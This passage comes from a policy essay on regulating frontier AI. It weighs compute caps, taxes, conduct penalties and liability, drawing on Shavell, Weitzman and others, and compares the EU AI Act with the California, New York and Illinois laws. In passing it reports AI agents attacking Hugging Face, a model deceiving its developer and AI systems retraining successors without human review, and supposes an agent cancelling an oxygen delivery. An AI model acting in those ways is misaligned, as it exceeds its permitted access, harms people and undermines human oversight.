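In *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer (2001) explain why governments often limit a quantity when a tax might seem more efficient. They argue that officials can observe breaches of a quantity limit more easily, which makes the limit cheaper to enforce. During a closed fishing season, for example, any boat with its nets out is evidence of an offence, whereas a tax on the catch requires someone to weigh the fish.

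In AI regulation, the argument can favour a compute cap even if an activity rule is better targeted. The company in the earlier example stood to gain $10 billion and could pay at most $30 billion, so no fine could deter it at a 20% chance of punishment. If officials had a 50% chance of proving a breach of a compute cap, any penalty above $20 billion would deter it.

Tracking compute works only if companies need to exceed the cap to do the dangerous work. METR's findings give some reason to doubt that they do. According to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up at Anthropic. An official who tracked only training compute would have missed the change.

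The argument that breaches of caps are easier to prove applies better to some caps than to others. A breach of a limit on the chips at a site is easy to observe, like fishing in a closed season, because an inspector can count the chips. A breach of a limit on a single training run is harder to observe because one run can look like several. If proving that breach requires the developer's code and messages, the cap loses much of its advantage over an activity rule.

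### Enforcement abroad

A treaty can let inspectors enter a foreign data centre, count the chips and check the power supply before any harm occurs. Chip-making countries can also refuse to sell chips to countries that reject inspections. This approach depends on wide participation. Heim, Fist and colleagues warn that AI work could move to places with less oversight if only some governments adopt the rules.

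A small error in counting chips could hide a large training run. Suppose a country declares a million H100s, and inspectors can establish the true number only to within 5%. As many as 50,000 chips could go undeclared. At 40% utilisation, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 59 days, or reach the treaty drafts' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 14 hours. A strict treaty would therefore need a much more accurate count, as well as ways to find undeclared sites.

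A treaty can also include an activity rule, but inspectors would then need to read a foreign laboratory's code, logs and messages. Governments are likely to resist this more than a count of chips, especially if the laboratory also does military work. Without such access, inspectors could confirm that a site existed but not what its models were doing.

National penalties are harder to enforce abroad. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so a 20-year sentence would be little threat to an engineer in Shenzhen who never left the country. Liability can be enforced only if a court has jurisdiction over the developer and can reach its assets. In March 2025, a federal judge ordered China to pay Missouri more than $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment early in the Covid-19 pandemic. China had not taken part in the case, and Missouri can collect only from Chinese assets that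 the law allows it to seize.

Liability works better against a company that does business in the victim's country, because the company has customers and revenue there to lose. OpenAI does business in Australia, but a claim over the Medicare incident would still depend on proving what happened, and OpenAI probably holds most of the records in the United States.

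## Choosing between a cap and liability

Economists who study law have long compared rules that apply before an accident with payments made after one. They mostly considered cars, factories and pollution, but their tests depend on factors such as who can pay and how quickly harm grows, which a drafter can also consider for AI.

Some arguments against harm-based liability don't count against conduct penalties, which, like caps, can apply before anyone is hurt.

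### Shavell's four points

According to Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), whether liability or regulation works better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability leaves precautions to the person who creates the risk, who usually knows most about it. A man cutting down a tree in his garden knows at least as well as any official whether it might hit his neighbour's garage. A regulator who can't see how the risk differs from case to case has to set one standard for everybody.

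Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), gives an example in which accidents would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on who causes them. The best uniform standard requires everyone to spend $86.12 on care, which is right for someone who would cause $55,000 of harm but too much for people who would cause less and too little for people who would cause more. A compute cap likewise sets the same limit for a company with strong safeguards and one with none.

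An AI developer knows its own safeguards better than an official does, but it may not know how dangerous its next model will be. Shavell also finds that regulation does better than liability when only the regulator can see a risk and companies badly underestimate it. For example, a government might know from its intelligence agencies that a hostile state is trying to steal a particular kind of model. A cap would reflect that knowledge only if the number in the statute changed because of it.

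Shavell's model combines the questions of payment and lawsuits in a single formula:

> Harm the developer takes into account = chance of being sued × the smaller of the harm and its assets

The table applies this to a company worth $100 billion, using invented figures and assuming that every lawsuit succeeds.

| Harm | Size | Chance of being sued | Harm taken into account | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
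| A chatbot gives dangerous medical advice | $10 million | 50% | $5 million | 50% |
| A criminal uses a model to shut down a power grid | $50 billion | 40% | $20 billion | 40% |
| An engineered virus spreads | $1 trillion | 50% | $50 billion | 5% |
| Workers lose wages to automation | $200 billion | 0% | $0 | 0% |

The virus has a low share mainly because the company is judgment-proof. The lost wages have a share of zero because workers generally have no legal claim when a cheaper machine replaces them. Shavell adds that victims may not sue if harm is hard to trace, appears years later or is spread so thinly that no single claim is worth bringing.

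Liability can work better than regulation even when the incentives it creates are weak. In Shavell's example, liability works better than the uniform standard when each person has $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, and when the figures are $70,000 and 65%. The standard works better only when they fall to $60,000 and 50%. A drafter therefore has to compare the weakness of liability with the errors a uniform rule would cause.

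Liability has lower administrative costs because courts act only after harm occurs. Reviewing the 40 large projects in the earlier example costs $40 million a year. If an accident leads to a $100 million lawsuit once every ten years, the average cost is $10 million a year.

Shavell (2011), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argues that negligence costs less to enforce than regulation because courts examine behaviour only after harm, and that courts should therefore examine it in more detail than regulators do. A court could spend months on whether one developer's safeguards were reasonable, but an inspector with 40 projects could not. Conduct penalties don't have this advantage, because officials have to look for breaches whether or not anyone is hurt. The saving would also matter little if the first accident were a catastrophe.

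| Shavell's question | Harm-based liability | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | Stronger, because developers choose their own precautions | Weaker, because everyone has the same limit |
| Can the developer pay? | Weak for catastrophes | Stronger, because it doesn't rely on payment after a disaster |
| Would anyone sue? | Weak if harm is hard to trace or widely spread | Stronger, because it needs no victim |
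| What does it cost to run? | Cheaper while accidents are rare | Dearer, because officials check every large project |

For the chatbot's medical advice, knowledge and administrative cost matter most, and both favour liability. For the virus, the developer's inability to pay probably outweighs the other factors, so the drafter needs a rule that applies before any harm occurs. Shavell's comparison doesn't determine whether that rule should be a cap or a conduct penalty, since neither requires a victim or depends on damages.

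### Watching inputs or results

Donald Wittman (1977), in *Prior Regulation versus Post Liability*, asks whether the law should monitor inputs, such as a car's speed, or results, such as a crash. The answer depends in large part on the cost of monitoring each. In AI regulation, a compute cap requires monitoring an input, while harm-based liability requires monitoring results. A penalty for conducting automated research requires monitoring the research itself, which falls between the two.

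Officials do better to monitor results when harm is visible, traceable and small enough for somebody to pay for. Otherwise, they need an input that they can easily observe and that is closely connected to the harm. Compute is fairly easy to observe, but its connection to harm is loose, as the five invented projects showed. Automated research is more closely connected to the danger but harder to observe.

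*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) describes a similar problem. Officials can't easily measure how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but they can check whether the mine has installed equipment to prevent it. Likewise, nobody can measure how much a laboratory contributes to the risk of losing control of AI, but an official could check whether a named employee approves each change to a model's training. The example therefore supports requiring particular safeguards at least as much as it supports limiting the size of the mine.

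The prospect of paying damages can make a company more careful before a disaster, if the company could pay and expects a lawsuit. People often object that liability takes effect only after a disaster, but that is true only of the payment itself. The objection doesn't apply to conduct penalties. A prosecutor could charge the owners of the automated laboratory on the day it opened, if someone had discovered it.

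If the laboratory needs 90 days to build a dangerous successor and inspectors visit unannounced once every 180 days, they have an even chance of arriving in time. Visits every 90 days would always come in time, but the inspectors would still have to recognise what they were seeing.

### When to fix a quantity and when to set a price

A government can also discourage the use of compute by taxing it. Weitzman compares fixing a quantity with setting a price when the government is unsure about costs and benefits. With full information, either method would produce the same result. Without it, a government that caps compute fixes how much companies use but may misjudge the value of what they give up, while one that taxes compute fixes the cost of using more but may misjudge how much companies will use.

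Suppose one unit is 10²⁷ FLOP of R&D compute. If demand is high, an extra unit is worth $12 billion to companies at first, and this value falls by $1 billion with each unit they use. If demand is low, the value starts at $8 billion and falls at the same rate. The government has to choose its rule before it knows whether demand is high or low, and it thinks both are equally likely.

In the smooth case, every unit of compute does $5 billion of harm. In the sharp case, the first five units do no harm, but using more than five causes a $100 billion disaster. The table shows the value of the compute to companies minus the harm. It doesn't count the tax as a loss, because the government can spend the money.

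| Rule | Units used, low or high demand | Average gain, smooth harm | Average gain, sharp harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of $5 billion a unit | 3 or 7 | $14.5 billion | −$10.5 billion |
| Tax of $7 billion a unit | 1 or 5 | $12.5 billion | $27.5 billion |
| Cap of 5 units | 5 or 5 | $12.5 billion | $37.5 billion |

When harm rises smoothly, the $5 billion tax is best because companies use more compute when it is more valuable to them. When harm rises sharply, the same tax fails to prevent disaster whenever demand is high. The cap and a $7 billion tax both prevent the disaster, but the tax also stops a lot of harmless work when demand is low.

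Weitzman's formula expresses the comparison in terms of restraint, which here means giving up compute:

> Advantage of a price = σ² × (C″ + B″) ÷ (2 × C″²)

C″ is how quickly the cost of each further step of restraint rises, and B″ is how quickly the benefit of each further step changes, which is zero or negative. σ² is the variance of the government's error about the cost of each step. In the smooth case, C″ is 1, B″ is 0 and σ² is 4, so the formula gives 4 × 1 ÷ 2, the $2 billion difference between the best tax and the cap. A quantity limit does better when the benefit curve bends more than the cost curve. The formula is a local approximation, so it doesn't apply to a sudden jump in harm, but the same reasoning holds in the sharp case. Weitzman's example is a rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights would be efficient, but it might attract too few planes.

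Climate economists have applied this result to greenhouse gases. Newell and Pizer's *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* found that a price would produce several times the expected net benefits of a quantity limit. Pizer's *Climate Change Catastrophes* (2003) explains that a catastrophe challenges that intuition because avoiding it is worth a huge amount, while small changes on either side of the threshold matter little.

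Uncertainty about how dangerous AI is doesn't by itself favour a cap over a tax, and it doesn't appear in Weitzman's formula, because it affects a price and a quantity equally. The uncertainty can favour a cap if harm and demand for compute rise together. Companies might want extra compute most when automated research starts to work, which may also be when extra compute is most dangerous, and a tax would let them buy more of it then.

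A tax is also more useful when many producers have different costs, because it encourages those who can cut back cheaply to do so. The benefit would be smaller with a few frontier laboratories using similar methods than with a thousand varied factories.

In *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (2002), Kaplow and Shavell dispute that quantity limits can be better in principle, arguing that Weitzman's case for them depends on a fixed tax rate. A government could instead tax compute according to the harm at each level. If the harm jumps after five units, it would charge nothing for the first five and $100 billion for going further. Companies would stop at five, as they would under the cap. This argument holds if the government knows how much harm each level causes and the companies can pay. A company with $30 billion would treat the $100 billion tax as a $30 billion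 one, so the law would probably need a prohibition as well.

The sharp case also assumes that the government knows where the danger begins. Suppose the disaster is equally likely to start anywhere between zero and 20 units. Each unit then adds a 5% chance of losing $100 billion, or $5 billion of expected harm. This is the same as the smooth case, so the tax is better again, even though the disaster is still sudden. Sudden harm is therefore a reason for a cap only if the government has some idea of where the harm starts.

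That calculation gives every possible starting point a probability. Hill (2024) notes in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty* that Weitzman's result assumes probabilities for costs and damage, and that many people think climate uncertainty is too severe to justify them. The problem is probably worse for AI, which has no record of past catastrophes. A drafter who doesn't trust any of the probabilities could reasonably choose a low cap, but should defend it as caution, since Weitzman's result wouldn't prove it was best.

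### Calero's caps and taxes

Calero applies this reasoning to AI. He thinks hard caps suit misalignment and catastrophic misuse, where the harm may come suddenly, while taxes suit social harms that grow gradually. He proposes taxing R&D compute at rising rates below a hard limit, with no tax on small users.

Taxes have other advantages in his view. The most valuable projects can continue, the revenue can help people adapt, and companies become willing to pay more as AI improves, which relieves some of the overhang. But that growing willingness to pay also means a fixed tax slows development less each year. He makes an exception for cases where the highest bidders are also the most dangerous, which might be true if the concern is AI improving its own software.

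Calero deals with job loss separately, through a tax on the use of AI that rises with a model's capability. A flat tax would charge a simple model that helps a nurse write notes as heavily as one that replaces an office's staff. He would use the rising tax only if evidence showed that more capable models replace more workers. If replacement depended instead on how much people used AI, he would prefer a flat tax, and if AI didn't replace workers, he would have no tax.

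Calero acknowledges that officials would struggle to measure capability, and that customers could avoid the tax by using open models. Suppose a business pays $1 million a year for a commercial model and could run an equally good open one for $1.3 million. A tax above 30% would make it switch. The open model might replace just as many workers, and the government would collect nothing.

Calero notes that liability can work like a tax. The main difference is that a government must estimate harm before it can set a tax, while a court can look at what happened. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, finds that the law should use liability fully and add a tax only to make up for harm that nobody would sue over. Job loss is almost entirely harm of that kind. A tax can also charge a company in advance for the risk of a catastrophe it couldn't pay for afterward. A company worth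 $100 billion can't pay $1 trillion in damages, but it can pay $10 billion for a 1% chance of causing them, if someone can justify that estimate of the risk.

Because experts disagree about the risks of AI, Calero doubts that legislatures can write specific rules about them. This is a strong argument against a law that bans "misaligned" AI, but a weaker one against a narrow conduct rule. People who disagree about whether AI will take over could still agree to prohibit anyone from letting an AI system retrain its successor without human review. The argument doesn't apply to harm-based liability, because a court can award damages for an injury without a general theory of AI risk.

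### What a cap would cost in lost benefits

Opponents argue that bans would sacrifice medical and economic progress. In the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026), the think tank's president, Daniel Castro, says more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower families' costs.

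Even some people who want to ban superintelligence share part of this concern. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* opposes an American ban on data centres, partly because it would give up scientific and economic benefits. It cites AlphaFold, the protein model, as an example of what AI has already done for biology. ControlAI would prohibit superintelligence itself, a narrower ban that could let more of the beneficial work continue.

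Castro's statement doesn't estimate how large the lost benefits would be, but a drafter can work out how much safety a cap would need to buy. Suppose advanced AI would eventually save 100,000 lives a year, and a cap would delay all of these benefits by two years. If the cap is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would kill ten million people, it has to reduce the chance of that catastrophe by at least:

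> (100,000 × 2) ÷ 10,000,000 = 2 percentage points

If only a tenth of the benefits depend on models above the cap, the figure falls to 0.2 percentage points. It therefore matters which benefits need more compute than the cap allows. A cap on new training would leave existing models in use, and many scientific models are far below 10²⁶ FLOP. But medical advances that depend on general models above the cap would have to wait. The calculation assumes a two-year delay, so a permanent cap would need a much larger reduction in risk to justify it.

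In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, Castro (2025) proposes monitoring incidents and auditing high-risk systems instead. Audits could catch some problems before anyone is hurt, but incident monitoring relies on warnings, and a sudden catastrophe might come without any. Castro also described current systems as tools rather than autonomous threats, but he wrote this before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. That attack weakens his description, although it doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely.

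Liability can prevent useful work too. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that courts' mistakes make lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages companies from starting up and innovating. They suggest that officials find out in advance how risky companies are and set safety standards accordingly. A compute cap gives companies a predictable limit, but a FLOP count provides little information about how risky a company is.

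### Which instrument suits which risk

Small and catastrophic misuse need different policies. Liability suits ordinary fraud or a limited cyberattack, because victims can sue and a large developer can pay. Calero would use caps against catastrophic misuse, but a specialised biological model can need far less compute than a general one. A penalty for releasing a model without required safeguards would target the danger more directly, and officials can test a finished model for knowledge of pathogens.

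The case for a cap is strongest for loss of control, because the harm could be sudden, nobody could pay for the damage, and experts disagree about which safeguards would work. For recursive self-improvement, a conduct penalty fits better if small amounts of compute are enough to make progress, as in the automated laboratory. A cap on R&D compute becomes more attractive if progress depends on very large experiments.

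| Risk | Instrument favoured | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse with limited harm | Harm-based liability | Victims can trace the harm, and the developer can pay |
| Catastrophic misuse | Conduct penalty for releasing a model without required safeguards | Officials can recognise the dangerous ability before release |
| Loss of control | Compute cap | The dangerous system needs more compute than the cap allows, and officials know roughly where the danger begins |
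| Recursive self-improvement | Conduct penalty for AI-led development without human review | Inspectors can see internal records in time; if they can't, an R&D cap is better, provided progress needs large amounts of compute |
| Job loss | Tax on using AI | Harm rises gradually with use, and customers can't easily switch to untaxed open models |

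## Combining compute thresholds with duties and liability

The European Union and three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. These laws use a compute threshold to decide which developers owe duties and penalise those that don't meet them, but none of the laws caps compute.

### The 2023 order and SB 1047

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and share the results of their safety tests. It set a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order, but all three state laws use its 10²⁶ threshold.

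California's legislature tried something stricter in 2024 with SB 1047. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, the bill would have required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid critical harms, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Critics pointed out that ordinary models would cross the threshold as compute became cheaper, so lawmakers added a second condition, a training cost of at least $100 million. Fines for a first violation could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or $10 million for a $100 million model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

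The state laws that followed mostly require developers to publish and report information. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic supported them because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. A detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, while disclosure would supply the evidence for a better law later. By June 2026 he thought it was time for that law, and he called for mandatory outside testing above a compute threshold and a government power to block dangerous models.

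### Four laws compared

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Who can change the trigger | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General model above 10²⁵ FLOP, or a Commission decision | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
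| California SB 53 | General model above 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Legislature, with an agency's advice | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Legislature, with an agency's advice | January 2027 |
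| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Similar to New York, plus a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Legislature, with an agency's advice | In stages, with audits from January 2028 |

The EU threshold creates a rebuttable presumption that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue at the same time that the model's particular features mean it does not pose this risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties for systemic-risk models apply, and the developer can ask again after six months. The Commission can also impose these duties on a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its number of users.

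The EU can fine developers of general models up to 3% of their yearly turnover. That is lower than the 7% it allows for the most serious breaches, but much higher than the American fines. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, 3% is $900 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states.

The states' laws are alike because legislators copied from one another. New York's original bill used a compute-based test for large developers and allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test and cut the fines by 90%. Where the California and New York versions of a provision differed, Illinois legislators generally took the stronger one, according to DLA Piper (2026). They took whistleblower protections from California and the larger fines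 for repeat violations from New York. They also added a yearly audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first such requirement in the United States.

These fines may be too small to enforce even these modest duties. If a thorough audit cost $5 million, a company in Illinois could skip it every year and pay less in fines, at most $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. Bad publicity might still deter the company.

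Smaller developers may face no fine. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires every developer above 10²⁶ FLOP to report critical safety incidents, but its civil penalties section covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same gap. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no products would have to report incidents, but could not be fined under either section for failing to do so.

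Large developers also have some control over what counts as a violation. All three states can fine a company for failing to follow its own safety framework, which the company writes and can revise. A company can reduce its risk of being fined by promising to "consider appropriate measures" if a test goes badly instead of promising to stop training, because the vaguer promise leaves almost nothing to enforce. Drafters can reduce this advantage by putting a few specific requirements in the statute.

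### What counts as an incident

How a law defines an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. In New York and Illinois, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a company with a similar incident in 2027 might conclude it had nothing to report.

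The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds a similar problem in the EU, where the reporting duty depends on a single definition whose scope is uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a site that distributes software, and it has not said whether it told the EU about the Medicare breach. The article suggests that the uncertainty may be partly to blame. Drafters who want near misses reported should list unauthorised access to outside computers as an incident, even if no one is hurt.

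### Changing the number

The laws differ most in how officials can update them. The Commission can amend its compute threshold without new legislation, although the European Parliament and member states can object. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements, but in its yearly report it can only recommend changes to the statute's definitions, which include the 10²⁶ figure. Officials in California and Illinois can also only recommend changes.

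Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold could therefore become outdated quickly, though the revenue test would exempt most of the additional developers from the heavier duties.

### Adding a test of revenue or spending

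Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) combines a threshold of 10²⁵ training FLOP with a requirement of either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending. The spending test covers laboratories that have investors but no products. The revenue test counts only income from AI, so a supermarket chain that trained one large model could not meet it through grocery sales.

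Covered developers would test for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. An agency would review the three numbers at least once a year. Fines would increase with a company's worldwide revenue and repeated violations.

Anthropic leaves open how the government should stop a dangerous model. In one version, an agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and would have to go to court to do so. This limits political abuse, but if the evaluator misses the danger and the paperwork is in order, the agency can't act on its own judgment.

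The table uses the five invented projects to show which developers each trigger would reach. It assumes that the companies with the careful model and the automated laboratory each earn $2 billion a year from AI, and that these are their largest models.

| Project | EU AI Act | Three state laws | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful general model, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Covered | Covered | Covered |
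| Climate model, 3 × 10²⁶ | Not covered, because it isn't general | Not covered, because it isn't general | Not covered, because the agency earns and spends too little |
| University safety experiment, 2 × 10²⁶ | Not covered unless released | New York exempts academic research at its own universities | Not covered, because the university earns and spends too little |
| Distilled model, 4 × 10²⁴ | Only if the Commission decides so | Not covered | Not covered |
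| Automated laboratory, model of 9 × 10²⁵ | Covered if the company sells the model in the EU | Not covered | Covered |

These results are much better than the cap's. The climate model isn't covered because the laws define a general model by its broad data and wide range of tasks as well as its compute. A careful company can continue its work, though it must complete some reports and tests. But a covered developer only owes duties, and none of these triggers makes it illegal to run the automated laboratory. Under Anthropic's framework, the company would have to assess the risk of automated research, and an agency might then restrict the model's release, but the laboratory could still operate without releasing anything.

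The state thresholds would also apply to the laboratory late. They add the compute for later training to that of the original run, and each new generation takes 10²⁴ FLOP. Starting from 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the laboratory could produce ten successors before the eleventh pushed the total above 10²⁶.

### Regulating large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose "entity-based regulation", which would apply to a company based on features of the company itself, such as its total yearly spending on AI research. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way because their risky products change quickly. The proposal would cover roughly five to ten companies in the United States.

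They compare it with two alternatives. Rules about uses, such as hiring or medical advice, leave developers free to experiment but burden every business that adopts AI, which can discourage adoption and so hurt developers too. Rules about models leave users alone but depend on criteria that may quickly go out of date.

Their argument also covers risks that don't belong to any particular model. A company may discover a training method that would let others build dangerous systems cheaply, or an employee may sabotage the computers that monitor its AI agents. A law that applies to the company can require it to protect its secrets and watch for sabotage before it has a new model to register. Such a law can also let officials see how the company works, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider perhaps the most important task while experts disagree so much about the risks.

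The combined approach is weakest when a small developer has a dangerous model. The start-up's distilled model took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which costs about $6 million at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation. A $1 billion spending threshold is more than 150 times too high to cover it. A $5 million threshold would cover it, but also a great many ordinary software companies. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly includes a finding that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation.

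Regulating the large company can still help with the small one. Anthropic's framework would have large developers watch for attempts to distil their models and report them to the government and to each other. This could have stopped the start-up while it was collecting millions of answers, but it wouldn't help if the start-up used a model that anyone could download. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that entity-based regulation should be the only kind, so a drafter could apply reporting duties to large companies and a narrow criminal prohibition to everyone.

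### Aguirre's mixture of a cap and liability

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre combines a hard cap on compute with liability that becomes stricter as a system becomes more dangerous. He would treat building and running a highly general, capable and autonomous AI system as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Liability for it would be strict. It would also be joint and several, so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of those responsible.

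A developer could return to ordinary negligence through a safe harbour, a set of conditions that excuse it from the stricter rule. Five kinds of system would qualify:

- one trained and run below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the cap
- a weak one, roughly below human expert level at its intended tasks
- a narrow one, with a limited and fixed set of tasks
- a passive one, which can do very little without direct human control
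- one whose developer can show that the expected harm is negligible

The developer would only need to supply credible estimates to qualify for the compute safe harbour, but would need a safety case that an agency or an approved auditor accepts to qualify for the other safe harbours.

Suppose a company uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train an assistant that writes reports as well as an expert but can't act on its own. Aguirre's safety rules depend on how many of three qualities a system has: autonomy, generality and intelligence. This assistant lacks only autonomy, so the company must register it and get a safety case and independent audits approved before release. Because training used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a tenth of Aguirre's cap, the company faces only negligence claims.

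The company then trains a successor with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP that can run a client's purchasing without help. The successor has all three qualities, so a national authority must approve the company's safety plan before training starts. The compute safe harbour no longer applies. Asking a person to approve each purchase wouldn't make the system passive if a client could easily switch that step off.

Suppose a chain of clinics uses the successor to order supplies, and the successor cancels an oxygen delivery, causing $50 million of harm to patients. Under Aguirre's rule, the developer is liable even if it took reasonable care. A court assigns the developer 30% of the responsibility and the clinics 70%, but the clinics have only $5 million left.

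> Patients' compensation if each pays only its own share = $15 million + $5 million = $20 million
>
> Patients' compensation under joint and several liability = $45 million + $5 million = $50 million

The developer would pay three times its share, so it would have a reason to sell only to clients that use the system carefully and can pay for their own mistakes. Its executives and directors would be personally liable if they were grossly negligent or deliberately broke the rules, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

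The company wants to use 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for its third model. This exceeds the cap, so the project is illegal, no matter how good its safety case is, until governments agree to raise the limit.

The scheme handles the distilled model better than existing laws do. Aguirre includes the original model's compute, which brings the total to 3.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the start-up no longer qualifies for the compute safe harbour. The start-up couldn't pay for the damage from a blackout, but his rule also covers harm from a model's outputs, so victims could argue that the original developer is liable too.

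The combined approach handles the automated laboratory less well. The laboratory uses about 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total and runs its copies at a hundredth of the speed that would end the safe harbour, so it would face only negligence liability for the activity that Aguirre most wants to prevent. His requirement for approval before training could still stop it, if officials recognised that the system had all three qualities. A drafter could close the gap by denying the compute safe harbour to any system that helps train its successor without human review.

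The safe harbour's limit on running speed has the opposite problem, since a harmless chatbot could exceed it by becoming popular. Aguirre's outline of the liability rules doesn't include compulsory insurance, so the judgment-proof problem remains for the largest harms. He intends the cap to address some of those harms.

### Regulation and liability together

Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, explain why governments use both safety regulation and liability, which economists had often treated as substitutes. If companies don't know how much care a court will require, negligence liability alone can lead them to take too little or too much. A safety standard can correct this, and the best standard is lower with liability in force than without it.

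A hypothetical example shows how a low standard can be enough. In it, a company can choose among three levels of security. The chance that the company has to pay damages depends on how likely victims are to sue and how likely the court is to find it careless.

| Spending on security | Expected harm | Chance of having to pay | Company's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $240 million | 25% | $80 million |
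| $60 million | $200 million | 25% | $110 million |
| $100 million | $50 million | 10% | $105 million |

For society, the $100 million system is best, because spending and harm then total $150 million, compared with $260 million for either alternative. Without a required minimum, the company would spend $20 million. If the law requires at least $60 million, the company chooses the $100 million system, because the cheaper remaining option would add more in liability than it saves in spending. The regulator doesn't need to know the ideal level of spending to get this result. But a minimum doesn't help when uncertainty makes companies spend too much, and liability doesn't work if the company can't pay.

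This argument supports combining liability with a required precaution, such as security or human review. It supports a compute cap less strongly, because a company at the cap may be taking a lot of care or very little.

Amodei also wants both. In a passage from his November essay that thezvi quotes, he writes that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". He does not think liability alone is enough, and he wants companies to pay only when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. In the clinic example, a careful developer would owe the patients nothing. This rule is much milder than Aguirre's or Weil's, and Amodei runs a company that would have to pay under theirs.

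The New York and Illinois laws are close to his position. They give victims no new right to sue over a violation but leave existing claims intact. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that in California, employees who face retaliation for whistleblowing can bring their own lawsuits. Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, would also keep ordinary liability law in place for at least the next few years, though he thinks it may eventually need major changes for the AI industry to stay healthy.

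### Whether compliance should be a defence

American courts usually treat compliance with a safety law as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still decide that a careful company would have done more. With a compliance defence, proof of compliance would end the case. Developers would know in advance what they had to do, and a jury couldn't set a stricter standard after seeing the damage. The defence would also reward companies for following the rules, and it could save lawful projects that unpredictable lawsuits would otherwise stop.

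The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill separate from SB 315, would shield a frontier developer from liability for critical harms that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify for this protection by agreeing to follow EU safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

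In the earlier example, negligence law led a company to buy an $800 million security system to avoid $1 billion of expected liability. Under this bill, the company could avoid nearly all of that liability by publishing two documents.

Medical devices offer a better model. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker that had passed a quick federal review. The Court noted that such reviews took an average of 20 hours, compared with about 1,200 for full approval of a new device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked lawsuits over the design of a device that had gone through the full process. Following the same principle, a legislature could give AI companies a defence only for the particular risks that officials had examined in depth, and none for publishing a report. Even then, a company should lose the defence if it withheld a test result.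 No agency currently reviews frontier models thoroughly enough to justify much protection.

### One federal law or many state laws

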